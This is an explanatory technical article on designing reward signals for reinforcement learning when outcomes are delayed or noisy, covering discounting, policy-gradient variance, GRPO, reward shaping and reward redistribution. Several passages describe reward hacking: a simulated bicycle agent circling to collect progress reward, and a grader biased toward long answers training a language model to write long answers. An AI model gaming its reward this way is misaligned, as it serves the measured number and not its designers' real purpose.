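# Choosing Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning When Outcomes Are Delayed and Noisy

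## How a reward signal trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. After a decision or a series of decisions, the program receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that its later decisions earn more reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists applications including board games, robots, finance, healthcare and the training of large language models.

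Designers have to choose the number that the agent receives as its reward. In a board game the choice is easy, because the rules determine who won and the game is over within the hour. The choice is harder for hospitals, trading desks and streaming services, because the outcome they care about may arrive weeks or years after the decision, and much of it depends on chance. A patient may recover despite a poor treatment, and a foolish trade may make money. Designers can reward the late outcome itself, an earlier measurement that tends to go with it, or some mixture of the two, and the choice changes what the program learns to do.

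### The basic terms

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent uses the information it has about its situation, called the state, to pick an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on the state, and it usually gives each action a probability instead of selecting a single one. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game, a hospital stay, or a conversation with a chatbot. In the simplest problems, known as bandits, each choice brings its own reward and has no effect on later situations. Choosing an advertisement for a web page is roughly a bandit problem.

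What the agent tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that γ keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

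The choice of discount factor therefore determines how much delayed outcomes count. Suppose an agent acts once a day and the result it works for comes sixty days later. At γ = 0.99, that result enters the return at about 55% of its full value, and at γ = 0.95, at about 5%. A designer who picks 0.95 has almost removed the result from training, perhaps without meaning to.

Standard training looks for the policy with the highest average return, regardless of how much returns vary. To find it, the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome, which is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes the difficulty as distinguishing outcomes due to luck from those due to informed decisions.

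### Two ways of learning from reward

One approach is to estimate values. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return that the current policy collects from that state onwards. An agent with good estimates can act well by preferring actions that lead to valuable states. It improves each estimate by moving it a small step α towards a target:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α · (target − V(sₜ))

Monte Carlo methods use the return Gₜ that the agent received as the target, so they have to wait for the episode to finish. That target is right on average but noisy, because it includes the effect of every random event between the present step and the end. According to the textbook chapter *RL monte carlo methods*, when returns are averaged, the error falls with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

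Temporal-difference methods instead use the target rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁), which is the reward just received plus the discounted current estimate of the next state's value. The practical difference, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that an agent can compute this target at every step without waiting for the rest of the episode. This reduces variance because the target includes the randomness of only one step, but it adds bias because the target relies on an estimate, which is poor early in training. Information about a late reward also spreads backwards gradually. In the simplest version, with value estimates starting at zero, the first success changes only the value of the last state before the reward, the next success reaches the state before that, and so on.

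The other approach adjusts the policy directly. In a policy gradient method, the algorithm tries actions, looks at the returns that followed, and makes the actions with good returns more probable. The paper *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) uses a standard version named REINFORCE, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction

average of (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The second factor is the change in the parameters that would make the chosen action aₜ more likely in state sₜ. The first factor sets the size of that change and whether it is applied or reversed. The term b(sₜ) is the baseline, an estimate of the usual return in that state. Suppose two actions bring returns of 101 and 99. Without a baseline, the algorithm strongly reinforces whichever action it takes, and it favors the better one only through the small difference between two large updates. With a baseline of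 100, it makes the first action more likely and the second less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged and usually makes individual updates less erratic, as Pignatelli and colleagues note.

The natural baseline is the value of the state, V(s). The advantage of an action a is the average return after taking it in state s, written q(s, a) in textbooks, minus this baseline: A(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

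### Group-relative policy optimisation

For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The reward often comes only after the last token. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate values along the way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses less memory and computation because it needs no value network.

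1. Sample a group of answers to the same question and score each one. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 answers per question.
2. Subtract the group's mean score from each score.
3. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome serves as the advantage.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a group of five answers to a maths problem, three right (score 1) and two wrong (score 0). Subtracting the mean score (0.6) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.49) gives each right answer an advantage of about +0.8 and each wrong one about −1.2. The mean can replace the value network because the average score of many answers to one question estimates that question's value. The full method also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

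An outcome reward gives the finished answer a single score, so every token in the answer receives the same advantage. A correct step in a wrong solution is therefore penalised as much as the mistake that made the solution wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a process reward, in which a second model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the current and later steps.

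Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If one answer in ten is right, its advantage is 3, but if five in ten are right, each of the five has an advantage of only 1. The same book mentions a 2025 proposal to drop the division, though this weakens the signal from hard questions on which a few answers succeed. If every answer fails, subtracting the mean leaves zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes a milder form of this on hard problems, where most sampled answers score 0 and the group offers little guidance.

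Subtracting the group mean removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but not the luck in scoring a single answer. It also requires several attempts from an identical starting point, which is possible with a maths problem but not with a patient.

### Delayed, sparse, noisy and systematically wrong rewards

A delayed reward arrives long after the action that earned it, as when a gardener prunes an apple tree in February and counts the apples in October. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two sources of delay. In some tasks, later actions also have to succeed, as when an agent must pick up a key now to open a door much later. In others, later actions have little effect and the result just comes late. Many algorithms give most of the credit to the most recent actions, even though in the second kind of task those actions had almost no effect on the result.

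A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so the difficulty is to find a success by chance in the first place. The reward need not be delayed. When someone tries combinations on a bicycle lock, the right one opens it at once, but a near miss gives no hint that it was close.

Noise is variation in the reward that the action did not cause and that averages out over many trials. If an ice-cream seller changes the recipe, sales will still rise on hot days and fall on rainy ones, so the effect of the recipe shows only after many days of both.

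Systematic error does not average out, so more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. A call centre that pays its staff per call completed, for example, will get short calls and customers who ring back. Systematic error does damage when it differs from one action to another. Under GRPO, a grader that adds 0.1 to every answer changes no advantage, while one that adds 0.1 only to long answers trains the model to write long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward in ways that do not serve the designers' purpose. The classic case, which Bahrpeyma retells, is a simulated bicycle from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in circles and collect that reward without ever arriving.

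The literature does not always separate these terms so clearly. Pignatelli and colleagues say that writers often confuse sparse with delayed rewards, but they also class very random environments as sparse, because in both cases the action has little influence on the outcome. That grouping makes sense for measuring how weak a signal is, but it is less helpful for choosing a remedy. The ice-cream seller needs a long record of sales to average out the noise, whereas averaging over failed combinations will not open the lock, because the reward there is sparse rather than noisy.

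### What designers want, what they train on and what they watch

In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) faced most of these problems when they set out to recommend newly released podcasts on Spotify that people would still be playing two months later. The outcome they cared about was a listener's average engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation. Clicks are available almost immediately, but they can favour shows that people try once and drop. The 60-day figure is much closer to what Spotify wants, but it does not exist yet for a new release.

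Credit assignment is fairly easy here, since each listener's 60 days belong to one recommendation. The delay is a problem because the service makes a new batch of recommendations every day, so it sends out about 60 batches before it sees the first full result.

The true objective is the outcome the designers want, whether or not they can measure it in time. Here, it is listening over two months. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase. It could be the 60-day figure, after a long wait, or a proxy, which is an earlier or less noisy measure used in place of the true objective, such as clicks. Medical statisticians call such measures surrogate outcomes, for instance cholesterol in place of heart disease. Zhang and colleagues took a middle course by having the system act on a forecast of the 60-day figure, which it updates with each day's listening.

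A monitored measure is a quantity that the designers record and use to judge the agent but keep out of its training. Suppose the podcast service also counted cancelled subscriptions but never fed that count to the algorithm. If engagement and cancellations rose together, the designers would have reason to examine the recommendations. The count is useful because training does not directly reward the algorithm for lowering it.

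The same quantity, such as clicks, may be the training reward one year and a monitored measure the next. Even the true objective can be a substitute for something harder to measure. *Impatient Bandits* starts with users' long-term satisfaction and uses 60 days of engagement as a measurable substitute. This substitute is imperfect, because it counts someone who falls asleep to a podcast every night as an engaged listener.

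### Four kinds of evidence

To decide which of two training rewards is better, researchers must compare their effects on the true objective, which is delayed and noisy for them as well as for the agent. Zhang and colleagues approach this problem in four ways, and most studies of reward design use at least one of them.

A theorem holds whenever its assumptions are met, but it cannot show that a real service meets them. One such theorem gives an upper bound on regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option from the start. The bound falls as early signals carry more information about the delayed outcome. Among other things, the theorem assumes that one listener's recommendation has no effect on another listener. In a controlled experiment, researchers build the task themselves, so they know the true objective exactly and can vary the noise or delay, but the result may depend on how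 they built the task. Recorded data contain real outcomes, but only for the actions that people or older systems took, so researchers can only estimate how a new policy would perform, using a technique called off-policy evaluation. A field trial randomly assigns real users or patients to different policies and can measure the true objective directly, provided that researchers wait out the full delay and enrol enough people for the noise to average out.

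## Theory: what noise and delay cost the learner

A policy gradient algorithm uses a batch of episodes to estimate the average direction it should follow, because it cannot compute that direction exactly. Noise in the reward makes the estimate less reliable, and this effect grows with the number of steps in an episode.

### What noise adds to the policy gradient

Write uₜ for ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the parameter change that makes the action taken at step t more likely. In its original form, and leaving out discounting for now, REINFORCE multiplies the sum of these terms by the sum of all rewards in the episode:

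ĝ = (u₁ + … + u_T) · (r₁ + … + r_T)

Suppose every recorded reward also contains noise εₖ with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the actions and of the noise at other steps. The estimate then gains an extra term:

(u₁ + … + u_T) · (ε₁ + … + ε_T)

Because the noise has mean zero whatever the agent does, it doesn't change the expected gradient. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves this for REINFORCE and shows that the variance it adds falls as the number of episodes rises.

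The noise terms are independent, so their sum has variance Tσ². Each uₜ averages to zero given everything that happened before it, so the products of uₜ from different steps also average to zero. The squared length of the sum of the uₜ is therefore about cT on average, where c is the average squared length of a single uₜ. Multiplying the two results gives an added variance of about cσ²T². With c and σ both equal to 1, this is 100 for an episode of 10 steps and 10,000 for an episode of 100.

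If the noise enters only through one final score, the variance grows with T instead of T². Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare the growing sum of the uₜ to a random walk and point out that a single final reward multiplies every step of it. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives the same linear growth for language-model agents, assuming that the uₜ at different turns are roughly uncorrelated and similar in size, and that the return has little correlation with any one of them. The paper's alternative, evolution strategies, randomly changes the parameters instead of the actions, so it has no sum over turns, though its total variance may still depend on the length of the task.

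About half of the T² variance is avoidable, because an action cannot influence earlier rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* multiplies out the two sums and shows that the products pairing an action with an earlier reward average to zero, so the algorithm can drop them. The term for the action at step t then includes noise from only T − t + 1 steps. Summing over all steps gives T(T + 1)/2, which is 5,050 for 100 steps instead of 10,000. The formula with Gₜ in the previous section already includes this improvement.

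*Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) cites proofs of the stronger claim that the variance of the later-rewards-only form does not depend on episode length. Discounting can reconcile this with the T² result. If each reward counts for less the later it comes in the episode, the added variance stays below cσ²/(1 − γ²)² for any episode length. At γ = 0.99, that bound is about 2,500 times cσ².

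Variance matters relative to the size of the gradient. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate as the absolute value of its mean divided by its standard deviation, and cites 2008 experiments by Roberts and Tedrake in which this ratio tracked how well an agent learned on a fixed budget. Averaging over N episodes divides the variance by N. When variance grows with the square of episode length T, an agent whose episodes double in length therefore needs about four times as many of them to keep the variance the same. The signal often fails to grow as fast as the noise because, as Pignatelli and colleagues observe, each action accounts for a smaller part of the outcome as tasks become more complex.

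A good baseline reduces other parts of the variance but leaves this reward noise in place. Li and colleagues' baseline gives more weight to answers whose uₜ have accumulated a large squared length. In language-model training with 4 answers per question, it matched the results of using 32.

### Cheap noisy rewards and expensive accurate ones

A noisier reward is sometimes the better choice if it is cheaper, because the same budget then covers more episodes and averaging over them reduces the noise. Suppose an episode costs 1 unit to run and has a gradient variance of 1 before any reward noise. An expert's grade costs 4 units and adds no noise, while a quick grade costs 1 unit and adds a variance of 1. A budget of 100 units buys 20 expert-graded episodes, whose average has a variance of 1/20 = 0.05, or 50 quickly graded ones, whose average has a lower variance of 2/50 = 0.04. Timor and colleagues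 reduce the general problem to choosing one number, the amount to spend on grading each episode.

This works only if the quick grader's errors average out. Timor and colleagues also prove that if systematic error in the reward biases the gradient, averaging over more episodes does not remove the bias. Small errors can also accumulate over an episode. In the worst case, an error of 0.01 in every step's reward shifts the return by 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ = 0.99.

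### Twenty-five years to compare two trading policies

Designers meet the same arithmetic when they compare two finished policies. Suppose two trading policies differ by 0.05 percentage points in average daily return, and each has a daily standard deviation of 1%. The difference is worth more than 12 percentage points a year, so any fund would want to know which policy is better. The standard formula for the number of days each policy needs is

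n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

where δ is the difference and σ the standard deviation. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Here σ/δ is 20, so n = 2 × 7.84 × 400, or about 6,270 independent days for each policy. At 252 trading days a year, that is some 25 years. Half the difference would take a century.

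An agent can update its policy without waiting for statistical significance, but it learns from the same returns a significance test would use. After one year of independent returns, the worse policy still has the higher average return about 29% of the time.

Running both policies on the same days can greatly shorten the comparison, because a market-wide fall affects both and cancels out when the designers subtract one return from the other. This pairing multiplies the number of days needed by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two policies' daily returns. With ρ = 0.9 the comparison takes about 630 trading days, or two and a half years, and with ρ = 0.99 it takes about three months. Pairing therefore makes it fairly quick to compare two versions of a policy that hold nearly the same shares, but it doesn't help when the policies' holdings are unrelated.

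Positive correlation between days increases the time needed, because each new day adds less new information. If a policy's returns have a correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring days, decaying geometrically over longer gaps, the 25 years become about 30. Few markets stay the same for that long, so the answer might be out of date by then.

### How a maximum turns noise into systematic error

The noise so far has been harmless on average. Some algorithms turn it into systematic error. Q-learning, a widely used temporal-difference method, estimates the value q(s, a) of each action and updates it towards

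rₜ + γ · maxₐ q(sₜ₊₁, a)

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average, because the maximum picks out actions that have been lucky.

Hado van Hasselt illustrated the problem in 2010 with roulette. A player can choose among 170 bets or leave the table. Nearly every bet loses about 5 cents per dollar on average, so the player should leave. If the estimate for each bet has a standard error of 10 cents, the highest of 170 independent estimates will be about 27 cents too high, so a losing bet looks like a gain of 22 cents. The player returns to the same table after each bet, so Q-learning includes the inflated estimate in the target for every other bet, and the errors compound. In van Hasselt's simulation, Q-learning valued a one-dollar bet at more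 than 20 dollars after 100,000 rounds of updates.

His remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experience. One set picks the action and the other estimates its value, so luck that raised an action's estimate in one set doesn't raise it in the other. The estimates can then be too low instead. Designers who try twenty reward functions and keep the one with the best test score face the same problem, and can deal with it similarly, by measuring the winner again on fresh data.

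### Heavy tails

Averaging works well when extreme rewards are rare. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, give two bounds on the chance that an average of n rewards misses the true mean by a margin m or more. If the designers know only that the rewards have variance σ², the chance is at most σ²/(nm²). If they also know that no reward lies further than M from the mean, it is at most

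2 · exp(−nm² / (2σ² + 2Mm/3))

With a standard deviation of 1, a margin of 0.5 and M = 3, ruling out extreme values lowers the bound on the chance that the average of 100 rewards is off by more than the margin from 4% to 0.05%. For 200 rewards, the bound falls from 2% to about one in nine million.

Some rewards have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. Suppose the chance of a reward larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−a) for large x. When a is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, and the typical error of an average of n rewards shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/a)) instead of 1/√n. Halving the error then takes eight times as much data at a = 1.5 and 64 times as much at a = 1.2, compared with four times when the variance is finite. When a is 1 or less, there is no mean to estimate. With tails this heavy, one enormous reward can outweigh thousands of ordinary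 ones in the gradient.

Designers can keep single extreme values from dominating by clipping rewards at some limit, or by splitting the data into groups, averaging each group and taking the median of the averages. Clipping also introduces a systematic error, which is serious if the designers care about the extremes. For example, a policy that sells insurance against market crashes earns a little on most days and loses a large amount on a few, so clipping the losses makes it look much better than it is.

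### Delay within an episode

As the previous section described, the simplest temporal-difference method carries a late reward back one step each time the agent succeeds. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the updates also shrink with each step back. If all estimates start at zero and the step size is α, the first update for an action i steps before the last one is only α^(i+1) times the reward. With α = 0.1 and i = 10, that is one hundred-billionth of the reward. They conclude that when the agent's path varies at random, the number of updates needed to remove the bias in the estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

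The tiny first update does not prove this by itself, because later updates are larger. If the agent follows the same path every time and always gets the same final reward, the estimate ten steps back reaches half its correct value after a little over 100 episodes at the same step size. Learning is harder when paths vary, because each episode then passes information about the reward to only a few of the many states whose estimates depend on it.

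Eligibility traces, a common improvement, pass the correction from a reward directly to earlier actions in the same episode. An action k steps back receives weight (γλ)^k, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γλ = 0.9, an action 50 steps back receives about 0.5% of the correction.

Monte Carlo methods avoid this bias because they wait for the actual return, but they take on its full variance. For an action a in state s, that variance obeys a recursion:

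Var(return) = Var(reward) + γ² · [average Var(return) from the next step + variance of the next action's value]

Temporal-difference targets exclude the average variance of the return from the next step onward, because they replace everything that happens later with a fixed estimate. Monte Carlo returns include that variance, so without discounting, randomness in a late reward carries back undiminished to the value estimates for the actions that lead to it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues calculate that the number of affected estimates grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once nearly every reachable state is affected. In a simulated grid world with delays of 5 to 30 steps, the number of estimates with high variance rose exponentially. They propose reward redistribution, which moves the late reward to the steps that produced it.

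### The discount factor trades bias for variance

Each step back in the recursion multiplies the variance from later steps by γ². In the previous section's example of a result sixty steps away, γ = 0.95 reduces the reward's weight to about 5% and its variance to 0.2%. Its standard deviation also falls to about 5%, so its signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged. If the late reward is the only one, discounting therefore doesn't make it easier to distinguish from noise.

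Discounting helps when many later rewards don't depend on the action. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) considers the extreme case in which time steps are independent, so that an action affects only its immediate reward. Including later rewards then adds noise to the advantage estimates but no information.

Most tasks lie between these cases. Suppose an action changes a single reward d steps later, while every reward from now on carries independent noise of the same variance. The signal keeps a fraction γ^d of its size, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√(1 − γ²). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to

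γ^d · √(1 − γ²)

which is greatest when γ² = d/(d + 1). For an effect that comes ten steps later, the best value is about 0.95, and for one sixty steps later, about 0.99. A lower γ throws away the signal, and a higher one collects noise from rewards that the action did not influence.

A lower discount factor γ biases the agent toward earlier rewards. Suppose one action brings a reward of 1 today and another brings 1.5 in ten days, and the designers do not mind waiting. At γ = 0.99, the later reward counts for 1.36, so the agent learns to prefer it. At γ = 0.95, it counts for only 0.90, so the agent wrongly learns to prefer the immediate reward, however much data it has.

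### Waiting weeks for feedback

When each result belongs to a single decision, the learner doesn't have to divide credit among decisions, and the loss comes from waiting. This is true of the podcast recommendations, and of a clinic that gives each patient one injection and measures the effect sixty days later. In bandit problems like these, the loss is roughly the number of decisions made before feedback arrives, times the amount lost on each by not yet knowing better. The delay adds this amount to the regret once and does not make later results harder to learn from. It also limits how often the agent can improve. A policy gradient method that needs fresh results from its current policy, and waits sixty days for them, can make six rounds of updates in a year. Enrolling ten times as many patients reduces the noise in each round but does not allow more rounds. Discounting doesn't help either,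 because it gives late results less weight without making them arrive sooner.

A fast simulator would remove this kind of waiting, but an agent that makes sixty moves in a simulated game still has to work out which ones affected the result.

### One final score or a score for every step

Step-by-step scores ought to make credit assignment much easier, but they are expensive. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, found that in theory the gap can be modest. A shopper with a pile of till receipts that show only totals can still work out the price of each item, provided that the baskets differ enough. Their method does the same with recorded episodes:

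1. Split the episodes into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a reward for each step so that the steps add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals.
3. Use the fitted rewards to fill in the missing step scores on the second half, and train on those with any algorithm that expects step scores.

The error from the filled-in rewards grows as H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps, and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. Having only totals therefore adds error that is polynomial in H, not exponential. Jia and colleagues infer that any large gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from too little information in the outcomes.

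The result requires that the total be the sum of the step rewards and that the method be able to fit the true reward function. The data must also cover the new policy, meaning that they contain every state and action it would use, often enough. Covering whole episodes would be much harder. If old data came from coin flips between two actions over 20 steps, each action of the new policy would appear half the time, but its exact sequence of 20 would appear about once in a million episodes. The main technical step in the proof shows that coverage of single steps is enough.

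Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give a more exact result for the same kind of task, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. Learning from totals takes on the order of H⁴ episodes for a given accuracy, and they prove that no method can do better in general. For step scores, they cite a lower bound of order H³. If a method reaches that bound, learning from totals takes more episodes by a factor of H, and doubling the length of the task multiplies the data needed by 16 instead of 8. Their hardest case is a simple chain with two actions per step and no randomness in the state transitions, so the extra data is needed only because H rewards are combined into one number. Learning from judgements about which of two episodes was better, instead of numerical totals, leads to the same dependence on H.

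Learning can be much harder when an outcome requires every step to succeed. If a lock opens only when all 20 of its switches are right, nearly every recorded attempt fails, and a failure with 19 switches right looks the same as a failure with none. Ren and Xie prove that for such outcomes the number of episodes needed can grow as 2^H, even when the data cover single steps well. For 20 steps, their bound rules out good performance with fewer than about 260,000 recorded episodes. If each step were scored, the learner could work out each switch after a few tries. When the outcome is a sum over steps, each step changes the total whatever the other steps do, so Jia and colleagues' regression can separate their effects.

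The 2^H bound is a worst case, and a learner that already succeeds fairly often needs far fewer attempts. *h1* (2025) derives the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio for chains in which every step must be right. When the later steps seldom all succeed, the square of this ratio is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a 50-step chain succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts and a 100-step chain in about 0.003%. The longer chain needs nearly 200 times as many attempts for an equally clear gradient.

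### The critical horizon

Exponential costs can also arise because later steps blur the traces of earlier ones. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final outcomes it takes to tell whether one particular step was good or bad. He measures how different the two cases look immediately after the step by a number Δ², and assumes that each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference. After k further steps at most η^k · Δ² remains, and the number of outcomes needed grows as the inverse of that. With n outcomes, a test can therefore reach back only about

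ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps from the end. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes reach back about 110 steps, and doubling them adds fewer than seven. With η = 0.7 the same million reach back only 32. If nothing blurs the difference (η = 1), the limit disappears.

Sampling several continuations from the same starting point, as GRPO does, helps less than taking the same number of independent samples. Emadi shows that if the continuations' outcomes have correlation ρ, any number of them is worth at most 1/ρ independent samples. With ρ = 0.1, a group of 64 continuations is worth about nine independent samples.

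Emadi says Jia and colleagues' result does not apply to his setting because his coverage coefficient grows exponentially with the number of steps, whereas theirs has to stay bounded. His theorem also concerns tests that use only final outcomes, while their regression uses the recorded states and actions along the way. Ren and Xie's exponential bound holds even with good coverage and full records, because it comes from the product form of the outcome. So before relying on final scores for a long task, designers need to know whether the steps add up or must all succeed, and whether their data cover what a better policy would do.

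At the critical horizon, the learner cannot detect a bad step because the step hardly affects the outcome, given how the agent currently behaves afterwards. Missing it therefore does little immediate harm. At 110 steps in the first example, a good or bad step changes the chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage points when half of all episodes succeed. A bad step may matter more once the later steps improve. It also matters if the designers want every step to be valid, as in a mathematical proof, and not just a correct final answer.

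### How closely the outcome depends on the steps

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a model that writes out its thoughts and then predicts an outcome, with a reward that depends only on whether the prediction is right. It proves that the thoughts must contain information about which steps were valid if the predictions are accurate, the outcome depends closely on the steps, and the outcome cannot be predicted from the input alone. If a shortcut in the input predicts the outcome, the model can earn the reward without checking the steps.

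Few measurements of the gap exist so far. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, derives that learning to verify an n-step chain of reasoning with no redundant steps requires about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. For 20 steps, this ratio is 6.7. The thesis reports an observed ratio of 4.8 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but another passage gives 6.7 as the measured figure. Both numbers are far below the worst-case bound of 2^20.

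Adding up step scores can give a high total even when the whole process often fails. Emadi describes a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, so the summed score is nearly perfect, but all 100 are right in only about 37% of attempts. He proposes starting training with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and moving towards the product of the step scores as the policy improves.

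## Delayed rewards: moving or adding reward, in theorems and simulated tasks

When a reward comes late, designers can give the agent something earlier to learn from. Reward shaping adds reward along the way. Reward redistribution splits the late reward among the steps that led to it. Either change can make a different policy the best one, so much of the theory is about which changes avoid this.

### A safe way to add reward

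Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) settled the question for shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to a goal or, for a hospital patient, minus a score of organ failure. On top of its ordinary reward, the agent then receives at each step

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

According to the theorem, the policies that are best with this addition are exactly the ones that were best without it. The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each in the usual way:

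[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same goes for every later term except the last. The sum therefore telescopes to

γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the addition lowers every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. By the same argument, q(s, a) falls by Φ(s) for every action a in any state s, so the advantages do not change. If the interaction never ends, the result still holds when γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γ^T Φ(s_T) then shrinks to zero as T grows.

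Ng and his co-authors also proved that any addition without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such an addition without changing the best policy.

### A corridor with four rooms

Suppose an agent starts in room 1 of a corridor. At each step it can move one room left or right, except in room 1, where it can only move right. Reaching room 4 gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The table shows the reward for each move under two potentials, both zero in room 4, with γ = 0.9.

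| Move | No shaping | Φ = 1, 2, 3, 0 | Φ = 8.1, 9, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.71 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.9 |

Without shaping, the direct route has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With the first potential, its return is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 7 = 7.1. The return of a route that goes back to room 1 once before continuing drops from 6.56 to 5.56. Both returns fall by exactly 1, the potential of room 1, so the direct route is still better by the same margin.

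The second potential is the true value of each room under the best policy. Every correct move earns a reward of 0 and every step back brings an immediate loss, so the agent can judge a move without waiting for the end of the corridor. Designers rarely know the true values, but even the first potential, which is only rough, rewards moves in the right direction.

Shaping helps less with methods that use whole returns. The shaped return from step t is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), the same quantity REINFORCE uses with Φ as its baseline, so the noise in the late reward remains. Shaping can help temporal-difference methods more, because they otherwise carry late rewards back slowly.

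### Loops and endings

The bicycle from the first section circled because its reward lacked this subtraction, so it lost nothing when it moved away from the goal. In the corridor, the equivalent would be a bonus of 3 for each move to the right and no penalty for moves to the left. An agent in room 3 can then leave for a reward of 10 + 3 = 13. It can also walk between rooms 3 and 2 forever, which is worth 2.7/(1 − 0.81), or about 14.2, so the best policy under this bonus never reaches the exit.

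When the added reward comes from a potential, an agent gains nothing by walking in circles. Under the first potential, going from room 3 to room 2 and back adds −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.57. Without discounting, any loop adds zero.

The potential of a terminal state has to be zero because there is no later step at which to subtract it. Suppose room 3 also has a trapdoor that ends the episode with a reward of 8, which is worse than the exit's reward of 10. If the designer computes potentials from position and gives the space below the trapdoor a potential of 4, the exit brings 10 − 3 = 7 but the trapdoor brings 8 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 8.6, so the agent learns to take the trapdoor. Giving all endings the same nonzero potential does not solve the problem, because the leftover term γ^T · Φ(s_T) depends on how long the episode lasts. The potential also has to be zero when a time limit ends the episode in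 an ordinary state, which is easy to overlook when writing the code.

### Moving the reward to the steps that earned it

A designer who uses shaping has to guess a good potential. Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) to use past episodes to learn where the reward was earned.

1. Collect finished episodes together with their final returns.
2. Train a network to predict the final return at every step from everything that has happened so far. RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it.
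3. Give each step the change in the prediction as its reward.
4. At the end, add the difference between the actual return and the last prediction, so that the total stays the same.
5. Train the agent on these new rewards.

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and later open a door to receive a final reward of 1. After the agent's first step, the network predicts 0.2. The prediction rises to 0.7 when the agent picks up the key, stays there during the walk, and reaches 1 when the door opens. The first step therefore receives 0.2, picking up the key 0.5, the walk 0, and opening the door 0.3. These rewards add up to 1, and picking up the key earns the most.

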